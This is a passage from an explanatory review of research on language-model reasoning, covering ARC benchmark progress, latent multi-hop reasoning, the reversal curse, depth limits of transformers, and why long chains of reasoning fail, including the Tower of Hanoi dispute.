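This doesn't mean GPT-4 was as general a reasoner as the people in the study, who solved the problems without code. Lewis and Mitchell tested the model alone, while Webb and his co-authors tested it with a tool. Both results can be correct, and the disagreement is partly about whether keeping track of positions is part of analogical reasoning or a separate skill that analogy requires. That distinction gives little reason to trust the model without tools.

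### Finding a rule and carrying it out

The same problem arises with grids. Suppose a model infers the rule of an ARC puzzle and gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. On a 30 by 30 grid, it will produce a perfect answer only about 41% of the time (0.999⁹⁰⁰). An ordinary ARC score can't distinguish this model from one that finds the rule about 41% of the time and applies it without error.

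A solution is to have the model state its rule as a program and let a computer apply it. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, did this with GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 reads the examples and proposes many possible rules in English.
2. GPT-4 condenses these into a shorter list, or a person picks the promising ones.
3. GPT-4 turns each remaining rule into a program in the language Python.
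4. The computer runs each program on the examples. When a program fails, GPT-4 sees what went wrong and can revise it.
5. If a program reproduces every example, the computer runs it on the test grid.

With this method, GPT-4 solved nearly twice as many ARC puzzles as when it wrote the answer grid directly, though it still failed on most. So it could state the rule for at least some of the puzzles it got wrong when answering directly.

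Some of the success comes from checking the proposed rules against the examples. Suppose GPT-4 proposes K wrong rules, and each has a probability q of matching any one example by luck. If the matches are independent, about K × qⁿ wrong rules will survive n examples. When each example has only a yes-or-no answer, q is one half, so about eight of 64 wrong rules would survive three examples. When the answer is a large grid, q is tiny, so the examples rule out a much larger share of wrong rules. Even then, a program that stores the example answers and looks them up would pass every check but could not solve the test grid.

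Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied the gap between the two skills more directly in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*. The models proposed rules for several kinds of problem, including small grids and list functions. A program then tested the rules against the examples and reported the failures, and the models revised the rules over a few rounds. The models were very good at proposing rules when a program did the testing.

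The models were much worse at applying their own rules than at proposing them. When Qiu and colleagues asked a model to apply its rule to a new case, its answer often differed from that of a program following the same rule. People who can state a rule this simple can nearly always follow it, so a correct statement from a model was weaker evidence of understanding than the same statement from a person. Small changes to the examples also easily led the models to make mistakes.

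These two experiments weaken the claim that GPT-4 could not find abstract rules at all. It often found them when it had many attempts and something else rejected the wrong ones. On its own, it could not reliably tell which of its ideas was right, which people routinely check when they solve a puzzle.

### From 5% to above 90%

Reasoning models can do much of this proposing and checking in their own chain of thought, and their scores on ARC rose quickly. GPT-4o solved about 5% of a set of unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In December 2024, Chollet reported that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7% of them at roughly $20 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

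OpenAI had included most of the public training puzzles in o3's training data, which probably helped, but anyone could train on those puzzles. ARC Prize (2024), which holds an annual competition on the puzzles, reported that the competition's best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. Entrants to a separate leaderboard could use the largest language models and about 1,000 times the computing budget, but they made similar progress, so larger models and budgets had not been enough to take the lead before o3.

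The cost soon fell as well. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 65.7% at $0.51 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The cheaper o3 run scored ten points higher but cost about 40 times as much per puzzle.

By then ARC Prize had introduced ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but uses harder rules, often several that interact. o3 scored in the low single digits on it. xAI's Grok 4 scored about 68% on ARC-AGI-1 but about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, at $2 to $4 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.

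Models then began to score highly on the second test too. In December 2025, the start-up Poetiq reported 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at under $8 per puzzle, using its own scaffold around OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The table shows selected later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, with two models from 2025 for comparison.

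| Model | Date of score | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 2025 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 68 | about 16 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 94.5 | 72.9 |
| Beam 1.0 | October 2026 | 74.0 | 23.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | 22.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 |

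Ten entries on ARC Prize's list scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. That is probably about as high as the test can go, perhaps because a puzzle or two is faulty or ambiguous. But not every model released in late 2026 does well. Nemotron, from the chip company Nvidia, is lower on the list and scored about as badly on ARC-AGI-2 as the models of early 2025.

*ARC Prize 2025* describes a human study in which every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle proved solvable by people with no prior training. By that standard the human score is 100%, and no model in the table has reached it. Yet The Decoder called Poetiq's 75% well beyond human level. Both claims can be true if the 100% is what a group of people can solve between them and The Decoder was referring to a typical individual, who will miss many of the puzzles. The best models of late 2026 are clearly ahead of a typical individual.

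The result doesn't depend on enormous models with unlimited budgets, either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a goal of 85% on a private set of puzzles, with strict limits on computation. The foundation's *Leaderboard* gives the competition budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results announced on 4 December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. According to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

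Since the private puzzles were unpublished, Chen's system could not have memorised their answers. But by 2026 the format was seven years old, and developers could practise on plenty of public puzzles and generate more. Each rule may be new to the system even if it is very familiar with the general operations of falling, filling, copying and reflecting. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny for a language model, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, beating Grok 4's score from the year before. A high ARC score is good evidence of skill at finding rules in grids, but a system can evidently acquire a fair amount of that skill without being very useful for other tasks.

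ARC Prize has responded with ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with interactive games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The foundation is also preparing a fourth version, meant to require new ideas rather than new combinations of existing ones.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Even a correct grid may come from a rule the puzzle's author didn't intend. In the falling puzzle at the start of this section, sorting the digits in each column from smallest at the top to largest at the bottom gives the right answer for both examples. It also works for the test, where the right-hand column changes from 1, 6, 0 to 0, 1, 6. A person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this rule, because colours have no numerical order. A model that receives colours as numbers might find it quickly.

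Mitchell's group looked for such cases in reasoning models. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) returned to ConceptARC in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* and asked models including o3 for their rules as well as their answers. They then judged whether the models' rules, and rules written by people, captured the concept each puzzle was meant to test.

On the text version, the best models' grids were about as accurate as people's, but their rules relied on surface features of the grids considerably more often than people's did. On pictures, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but many of their rules captured the intended concept even though the models failed to apply them. Scoring only the finished grids therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract in text and understated it in pictures. GPT-4V's 25% in 2023 may have been misleading in the same way,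 since Mitchell and colleagues scored only its description of the grid.

This method also has a weakness, because a model may use one rule to solve a puzzle and state another, as people sometimes do. And an unintended rule isn't a mistake in logic if it fits every example.

We can test whether it matters without asking the solver for an explanation. The falling puzzle needs only one more grid, with a 6 above a 1 in the same column. A solver that makes the cells fall will leave the 6 on top, while one that sorts them will put the 1 on top. The scores above 90% don't show how often the models of late 2026 have found the rule that people find, but a benchmark could measure this by following each correct answer with a similar grid.

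## How many steps can a model take without writing them down?

Most people would answer the question "What is the birth year of the director of the 1991 film *Cape Fear*?" in two steps, first recalling that Martin Scorsese directed it and then that he was born in 1942. A model that can write before answering can put down Scorsese's name, which the question doesn't mention, and then recall the year. If it must reply with the year alone, it has to identify Scorsese internally or reach 1942 some other way.

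GPT-4-era models often failed at this even when they could answer both halves separately. Newer models still do considerably better when they can write.

### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those where it answers both component questions correctly:

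gap = 1 − N(both facts and the two-step answer right) / N(both facts right).

If a model gets both facts right for 80 films but gives the right year for only 48 of them when asked the two-step question, its gap is 40%.

Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes. Larger models knew more single facts, but the gap did not shrink. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap again on newer models in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, using four kinds of question, such as the capital of the country where a given park lies. They showed each model ten solved examples before asking for the answer.

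| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Compositionality gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | No | 72 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | No | 39 |
| GPT-4o | No | 49 |
| o4-mini | Up to 2,000 tokens | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Up to 2,000 tokens | 31 |

Larger models did better in the Llama family, though the gains had stopped by 70 billion parameters. Comparisons between sizes can also slightly understate the improvement in larger models. A question counts only if the model gets both underlying facts right, and a larger model gets more obscure facts right, so more questions count. If the added questions are harder, the gap between recalling facts and combining them can stay the same even when the model improves on every question that already counted.

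### Did the model take both steps?

A right answer is ambiguous too, because *Cape Fear* and 1942 may have appeared together in the training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore leaves out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together. Researchers can also look for the unstated middle fact inside the network.

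In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether three sizes of Llama 2 identify and use an intermediate answer without writing it down. Their 45,595 prompts included "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder. To test whether the model identified him, they checked whether his name had more weight in the network's hidden state for this prompt than for one about a different song, "Thriller". To test whether the model then used that answer, they changed the hidden state to give his name more weight and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it made for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

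The smallest model passed the test of identifying the singer 71% of the time and the largest 78%, where chance is 50%. On the test of using him, the smallest passed 64% of the time and the largest 61%. The smallest model passed both tests on 46% of prompts, against 25% by chance. Each figure comes from the layer that showed the strongest effect, and any increase, however slight, counted as a pass.

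So larger models got better at finding the middle fact but no better at using it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues suggest this may be why Press's gap did not shrink. They note that they followed only one possible route through the network and may have missed others. Results varied greatly with the type of question, and the evidence for both steps was strong in up to 23% of the types.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without writing any steps. Haiku came out in October 2024, just after the GPT-4 era. The researchers built a copy of parts of the network in which many components correspond to recognisable concepts. In this copy, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activated "Austin".

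The researchers then intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" components, it produced other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" components with those for "California", taken from a prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised the link from Dallas to Austin, this replacement shouldn't have led to California's capital.

The researchers also found a shortcut that ran alongside the two-step route, and both contributed to the answer. They chose this example from their successes. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

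Khandelwal and Pavlick found that a model can answer correctly with no sign of the middle step. When Llama 3 turned an English word into the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director generally didn't show up. The director may have been represented in a form their tools couldn't read, though a second tool gave similar results. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the middle fact was visible. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions the idea that each step has its own place in the order of layers.

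### Facts that never appeared together

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on the individual facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included two-step questions and answers, to teach the models to combine facts. The two-step questions for the other 243 pairs appeared only in the test.

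The models recalled the individual facts and could usually name the city of Russ's spouse if they first wrote down the spouse's name, "Hay". When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance.

This result does not prove that the models couldn't combine facts internally, because Llama 3 8B had some success on the same questions when both facts had appeared in one training document or were in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language. She is fictional, so nothing in the original training data could have linked her to Scala's creator.

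The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. If it had combined every pair of facts it knew, it would have answered roughly 65% correctly. By this rough estimate, its compositionality gap was about 70%. An accuracy of 20% is poor, but it is well above chance and hard to explain without some latent reasoning.

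Nobody has fully explained why two invented facts are so much harder. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the network learns "Hay" as something to output after "Russ", and separately as an input that leads to "Showing", and that the two internal representations may not match. Writing "Hay" down would solve the problem, because the model would then read it as an ordinary input. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the same failure in models asked for the birthday of a person's friend. In most set-ups, the models rarely answered correctly for people in a held-out group, even when they knew who the friend was and when the friend was born.

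### The reversal curse

Language models also show a related failure on inferences that take only one step. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models often learn a fact in only one direction. A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can say both what Hawthorne composed and who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but a model may be able to answer only one of these questions.

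"The Reversal Curse" trained GPT-3 on invented facts, some always worded with the description before the name and others with the name first. Given a description, the model supplied the correct name 96.7% of the time for the description-first facts and 0% of the time for the name-first facts, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Rewording each fact 30 times didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders.

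Berglund and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This evidence is weaker, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts appeared in which order in the training data, and GPT-4 may have withheld information about private individuals.

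The reversal curse is a problem with recalling facts from the weights, which training on "A is B" has adjusted to predict B after A. GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A" when "A is B" was in its prompt. The problem also depends on how the model was trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversed task for GLM and 0% for Llama, which has a different training objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got much better results on reversed questions by also training on text with the word order reversed and the names kept intact.

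### Why depth sets a limit

In a forward pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If one operation needs the result of another, the two have to happen in different layers. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

Writing removes this limit, since each new pass can start from what the model has already written. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a measure based on this idea: the length of the longest path of computation that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token.

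A network may not need the same number of steps as a person to solve a problem. The clerk from the first section, for example, reverses a list, crosses off the first item and repeats. Every two rounds remove one item from each end, so twenty rounds remove ten from each end. A solver that uses this pattern can skip the intermediate lists.

Depth also can't be the whole explanation for the failures above, because two recalls should fit easily into dozens of layers. The order in which the facts are stored doesn't seem to fully explain the failures either. A network that finds "Hay" in layer 20 can't use a fact about Hay stored in layer 10, but if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be about 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the early layers on one set of facts and later layers on the other to force the facts into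 the right order, and the models still failed.

### What the theorems say

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers, the kind of network behind these models, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if they answer without a chain of thought. These are problems that a circuit can solve with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of components that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The proof assumes that the transformer's depth is fixed and that the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

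In later work, they showed that transformers can compute more when they write out intermediate steps, and that the gain depends on how many they write. A logarithmic number of steps adds little. With a polynomial number and a small change to the standard design, transformers can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The result shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and a real model can make mistakes in the steps it writes.

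Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou studied a problem closer to the *Cape Fear* question. Suppose a prompt lists the director of each film and then the birthplace of each of n directors. A single layer has to collect information from both lists at once, so it can't use the director's name from the first list to pick out the right birthplace in the second. Describing the whole second list takes about n log₂ n bits. H attention heads that each pass on d numbers of p bits can bring together only about H × d × p bits. If the list takes more bits than that, the layer must get some questions wrong.

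For one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, H × d × p is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344 bits, which is enough for a list of roughly 4,700 directors. But the model has 28 layers, and a second layer can use the director's name the first one found.

Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the argument to many layers in 2024. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gives their condition. A transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if

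H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the guarantee of failure begins at prompts of about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, far longer than anyone could ever write. The theorem supports the general idea that depth matters, but it can't explain a wrong answer to any actual question.

All of these limits on depth apply to a model that answers without writing out intermediate steps. We can infer very little from them about a reasoning model, which may run thousands of forward passes before it answers.

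### What recent models manage

Kurtulush measured the practical effect on three small open models from 2024. The models answered school maths problems from GSM8K, which take two to eight steps, with a limit of either 32 or 2,048 tokens per answer. The comparison test was MMLU, which is multiple-choice and mostly tests knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K, short answer (%) | GSM8K, written steps (%) | MMLU, short answer (%) | MMLU, written steps (%) |
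|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 | 73.6 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1 | 91.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 84.4 |

Without written steps, accuracy fell as problems needed more steps, but with them it stayed roughly level. Some of the short answers may have included a little working, since 32 tokens is enough for a line of arithmetic, so the true single-pass scores could be lower.

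Newer models still depend on writing out their steps. GPT-5.4, for example, did much worse on the logic problems in *QMFOL* with reasoning switched off. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, made a more controlled comparison using logs of people joining and leaving projects. They tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options in one forward pass, and Qwen3.8-27B, which they ran both in one pass and with a chain of thought.

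| Question | Jev, one pass (%) | Qwen3.8-27B, one pass (%) | Qwen3.8-27B, written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to a user on one day? | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Which projects is the user in after one update? | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After two or more updates? | 84 | 77 | 96 |
| After sixteen updates? | 64 | 77 | 100 |

Removing the other users' entries raised Jev's score after sixteen updates to 100%, so most of the difficulty came from keeping one user's records apart from similar ones, rather than from running out of steps. The 100% doesn't show that Jev can take sixteen steps in a single pass, because whether someone is in a project depends only on the latest entry about that project, and a network can check all the projects in parallel.

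It's hard to give one number for the steps a model can take silently, because it depends on whether the steps have to happen in order, how familiar the facts are, and how much similar material surrounds them. One recall is usually reliable. Two in sequence often work but also often fail, even when the model knows both facts.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily help it when it can't write out its steps. Yang, Li and colleagues trained one-pass models of two sizes, starting from either a basic Qwen3.5 network or a version that had already learned to think before answering. On practical decisions, the two starting points gave almost identical results, 87.2% and 87.4% at the smaller size and 90.1% for both at the larger. On logs with two or more updates, the models that started from the reasoning version did worse, scoring 50% against 70% at the smaller size and 71% against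 76% at the larger.

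## Why does written reasoning fail as it gets longer?

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation than a single forward pass allows, but every step is another chance to make a mistake. GPT-4-era models often carried an early mistake through to the final answer. Reasoning models catch more of their mistakes and can reason for many more steps, though in 2025 they still failed on puzzles that a few lines of code can solve.

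### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. The chance of getting n steps right is then pⁿ, as it was for the cells of an ARC grid. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success rate per step (%) | Steps at which success reaches 50% | Chance of completing 100 steps (%) |
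|---|---|---|
| 90 | about 7 | 0.003 |
| 99 | about 69 | 37 |
| 99.9 | about 693 | 90 |
| 99.99 | about 6,931 | 99 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets the model solve problems ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

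None of the assumptions is quite true. Some steps are harder than others, and a model may get worse as its text grows. Errors also tend to cluster, because a model that has misunderstood a rule will probably misapply it again. This makes the chance of completing a long solution correctly higher than pⁿ. If all of a model's errors fall on one problem in ten, it still solves the other nine at any length. A model may also notice and fix a mistake, which can change the result most.

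### GPT-4 on problems of growing size

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on problems whose size they could control. They represented each solution as a computation graph, in which each node is a value and arrows connect it to the values used to calculate it. For 7 × 49, the inputs are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so one node holds the digit 3 and another the carried 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 and adding the carry gives 34, and putting the 3 after it gives 343.

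The graph's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer, which measures how many steps must happen in order. Dividing the number of nodes by the depth gives roughly how many values the solver has to handle at the same time.

They used three kinds of problem:

- **Multiplication** of numbers with up to five digits.
- **Logic grid puzzles**, in which the solver works out who lives in each house, and which car and sport go with each person, from clues such as "Arnold is in the third house".
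- **A dynamic programming problem**, which means one that a solver can break into smaller versions of itself. The task is to pick numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are neighbours. For 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5.

GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the easiest problems to nearly zero on the hardest. Prompts with fully worked solutions helped on smaller problems, but the benefit disappeared as the problems grew.

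To test whether lack of practice explains the failure, Dziri and colleagues gave GPT-3 extra training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions gave the same pattern, and so did continuing for far longer than seemed useful, at a cost of $50,000. The way models split numbers into tokens doesn't seem to explain the failure either, because a smaller model trained from scratch with one token per digit still failed at three-digit multiplication.

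### Signs of matching fragments

Dziri and colleagues think the models match fragments of a problem to fragments they saw in training. To test this, they took each value in a solution's graph, together with all the calculations leading to it, and counted how often that exact fragment occurred in the training data. Fragments from problems the model got right occurred much more often than fragments from problems it got wrong.

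This is a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier. It comes from GPT-3's extra training, where the researchers knew what the model had seen. They couldn't do the same analysis for GPT-4.

Their analysis of errors is more persuasive. A *local error* is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, while a *propagation error* is a correct calculation from inputs that were already wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, both for GPT-4 and for the specially trained GPT-3, so the models could do most single steps but failed to get a whole series right. In a *restoration error*, a wrong calculation produces the right value. GPT-3 hadn't practised multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, and when it got these right, 82.3% of its solutions contained at least one error in the working, so the written steps can't have been the whole source of those answers.

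Some parts of an answer are also easy to get without doing the full calculation. The product 347 × 568 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. Dziri and colleagues measured such shortcuts with relative information gain,

[H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y),

where H is uncertainty, Y is a digit of the answer and X is some part of the question. The value is 1 if X determines Y completely and 0 if it gives no information. The last digits of the two numbers score 1 for the last digit of the product. The first digits are also a good guide to the first digit of the answer, and the models' partly correct answers followed both patterns.

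All this is strong evidence that GPT-3 did not learn a general method of multiplication from these examples. The evidence for GPT-4 shows that errors accumulated, but it is much less informative about whether the model's correct steps came from matching fragments.

### When a model contradicts its own steps

A chain of thought is useful only if later steps agree with earlier ones. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, tested this by replacing part of a question with the model's own answer to that part. For example, they might ask a model for 2 × 3, then (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), then 6 + (6 / 2). The model is compositionally consistent if it gets 2 × 3 right and gives the same answer to both longer expressions.

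In arithmetic with numbers up to 999 and up to five levels of brackets, GPT-4 gave the same answer to both versions of a problem less than half the time. When translating questions about US geography into a database language, it was consistent less than 65% of the time. In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies that Chen and colleagues counted across all the models, the model answered the smaller sum correctly but gave different answers to the two versions of the larger one.

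The second failure is that models can fail to predict their own output. To give only the running time of the best film of 2022, a model must first choose a film without writing it down. Chen and colleagues asked models to identify their own continuation of a text among five options, where random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4 scored 17.9% to 27.4% on Wikipedia articles but reached 59.9% on everyday conversations.

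Both tests required a direct answer, so they partly measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The arithmetic scores also rose with general accuracy, which suggests that many of the contradictions were ordinary miscalculations rather than a separate fault.

### How training teaches a model to check

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its work without a separate reward for checking. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and makes a mistake in 30 of them. In ten of those, it happens to write something like "wait, that can't be right", then goes back and fixes the mistake. Training makes everything written in the 80 successful attempts more probable, including those ten corrections. After training on many problems, the model checks its work and backtracks regularly.

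This breaks the pⁿ model, as we can see from a formula in *Faith and Fate*. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at any step, c the chance of getting back on track after a mistake, and sₙ the chance of being right after n steps. Then

sₙ = (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁).

The first term covers solutions that were right and stayed right, and the second covers those that were wrong and recovered. As a solution gets longer, sₙ approaches c / (c + ε).

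A model that makes an error at 1% of steps and never recovers has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps correctly. If it also has a 1% chance of recovering at each step after an error, it will be right half the time however long the solution is. With a 9% chance of recovering, it will be right 90% of the time. Dziri and colleagues assumed that recovery was much less likely than error, because they were considering recovery by luck, and concluded that failure was almost certain on long problems. That conclusion does not apply to a model that has learned to look for its mistakes.

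In practice, a mistake made 300 steps ago may be much harder to find than one in the previous line, and a model can write a lot of text rechecking work that was already correct.

Training may also mostly make existing abilities more reliable. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, letting both generate the same total amount of text. The ordinary models could make many short attempts at a problem, and one correct attempt was enough. They did about as well as the reasoning models on an older set of maths problems, but worse on newer competition problems. The comparison also depends on someone other than the model recognising the correct attempt, which a user with a new problem usually can't do.

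### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Apple paper mainly tested whether reasoning models still break down on long problems. It used four puzzles with adjustable sizes, and the Tower of Hanoi received the most attention. In this puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

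To move n disks, the player must move the top n − 1 out of the way, then move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The last column of the table applies the pⁿ model to an imaginary solver that gets 99.73% of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution (%) |
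|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92 |
| 7 | 127 | 71 |
| 8 | 255 | 50 |
| 9 | 511 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.002 |

Shojaee and colleagues found that the accuracy of models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to collapse at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then fell to about zero. Near this point the models also started writing less, although most were still well below their output limits. The researchers interpret this as a basic limit on how reasoning models scale.

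A collapse alone is weak evidence of a special limit. The hypothetical solver in the table never gets worse at making individual moves, yet it goes from usually succeeding to almost always failing within three disks.

Other results from the paper are harder to explain with a constant error rate. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40. A solver with that error rate would complete only about half of all five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but failed before move 50 with twelve. So the models seem to have become less accurate at individual moves as the puzzle grew. Giving them the full algorithm made little difference.

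One reply was that the models had run out of tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Claude Opus, estimates that each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes about ten tokens. A limit of 64,000 tokens would then be enough for twelve disks, and eight disks would need only about 2,550. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. One transcript does include a statement that the model was stopping to avoid a very long answer. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not a wrong move near the beginning.

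Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, because they often made legal moves back and forth without progress. The exact point of failure is uncertain because there were only ten attempts per size, but output length clearly wasn't the main problem.

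Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Their accuracy was very high, though Lawsen reports only a few preliminary trials. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled the program. Still, the result fits the Apple finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the models already had a method and failed when they had to carry it out move by move.

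Lawsen's criticism was decisive for another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who can be left with whom. The Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to get six or more pairs across in a boat for three people, which is impossible. They removed these cases from a revised version of the paper, but argued that their conclusion still held because models failed with only three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

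Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that this failure did not occur on every long puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the smallest puzzles, and it also solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is long but repetitive, since two pairs cross and one pair rows back until everyone is over. With five pairs and the smaller boat, there are very few valid solutions, and the model has to search for one.

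The number of moves alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A reasoning model can go on for hundreds of moves when each follows easily from the last, but can fail much earlier when it has to keep track of a complicated position or search for the right move.

### Carrying out a plan for thousands of steps

Sinha and colleagues removed the need for search. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied all the necessary knowledge and steps, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

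When the models had to answer immediately, nearly all of them were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although smaller ones could also do a single step.

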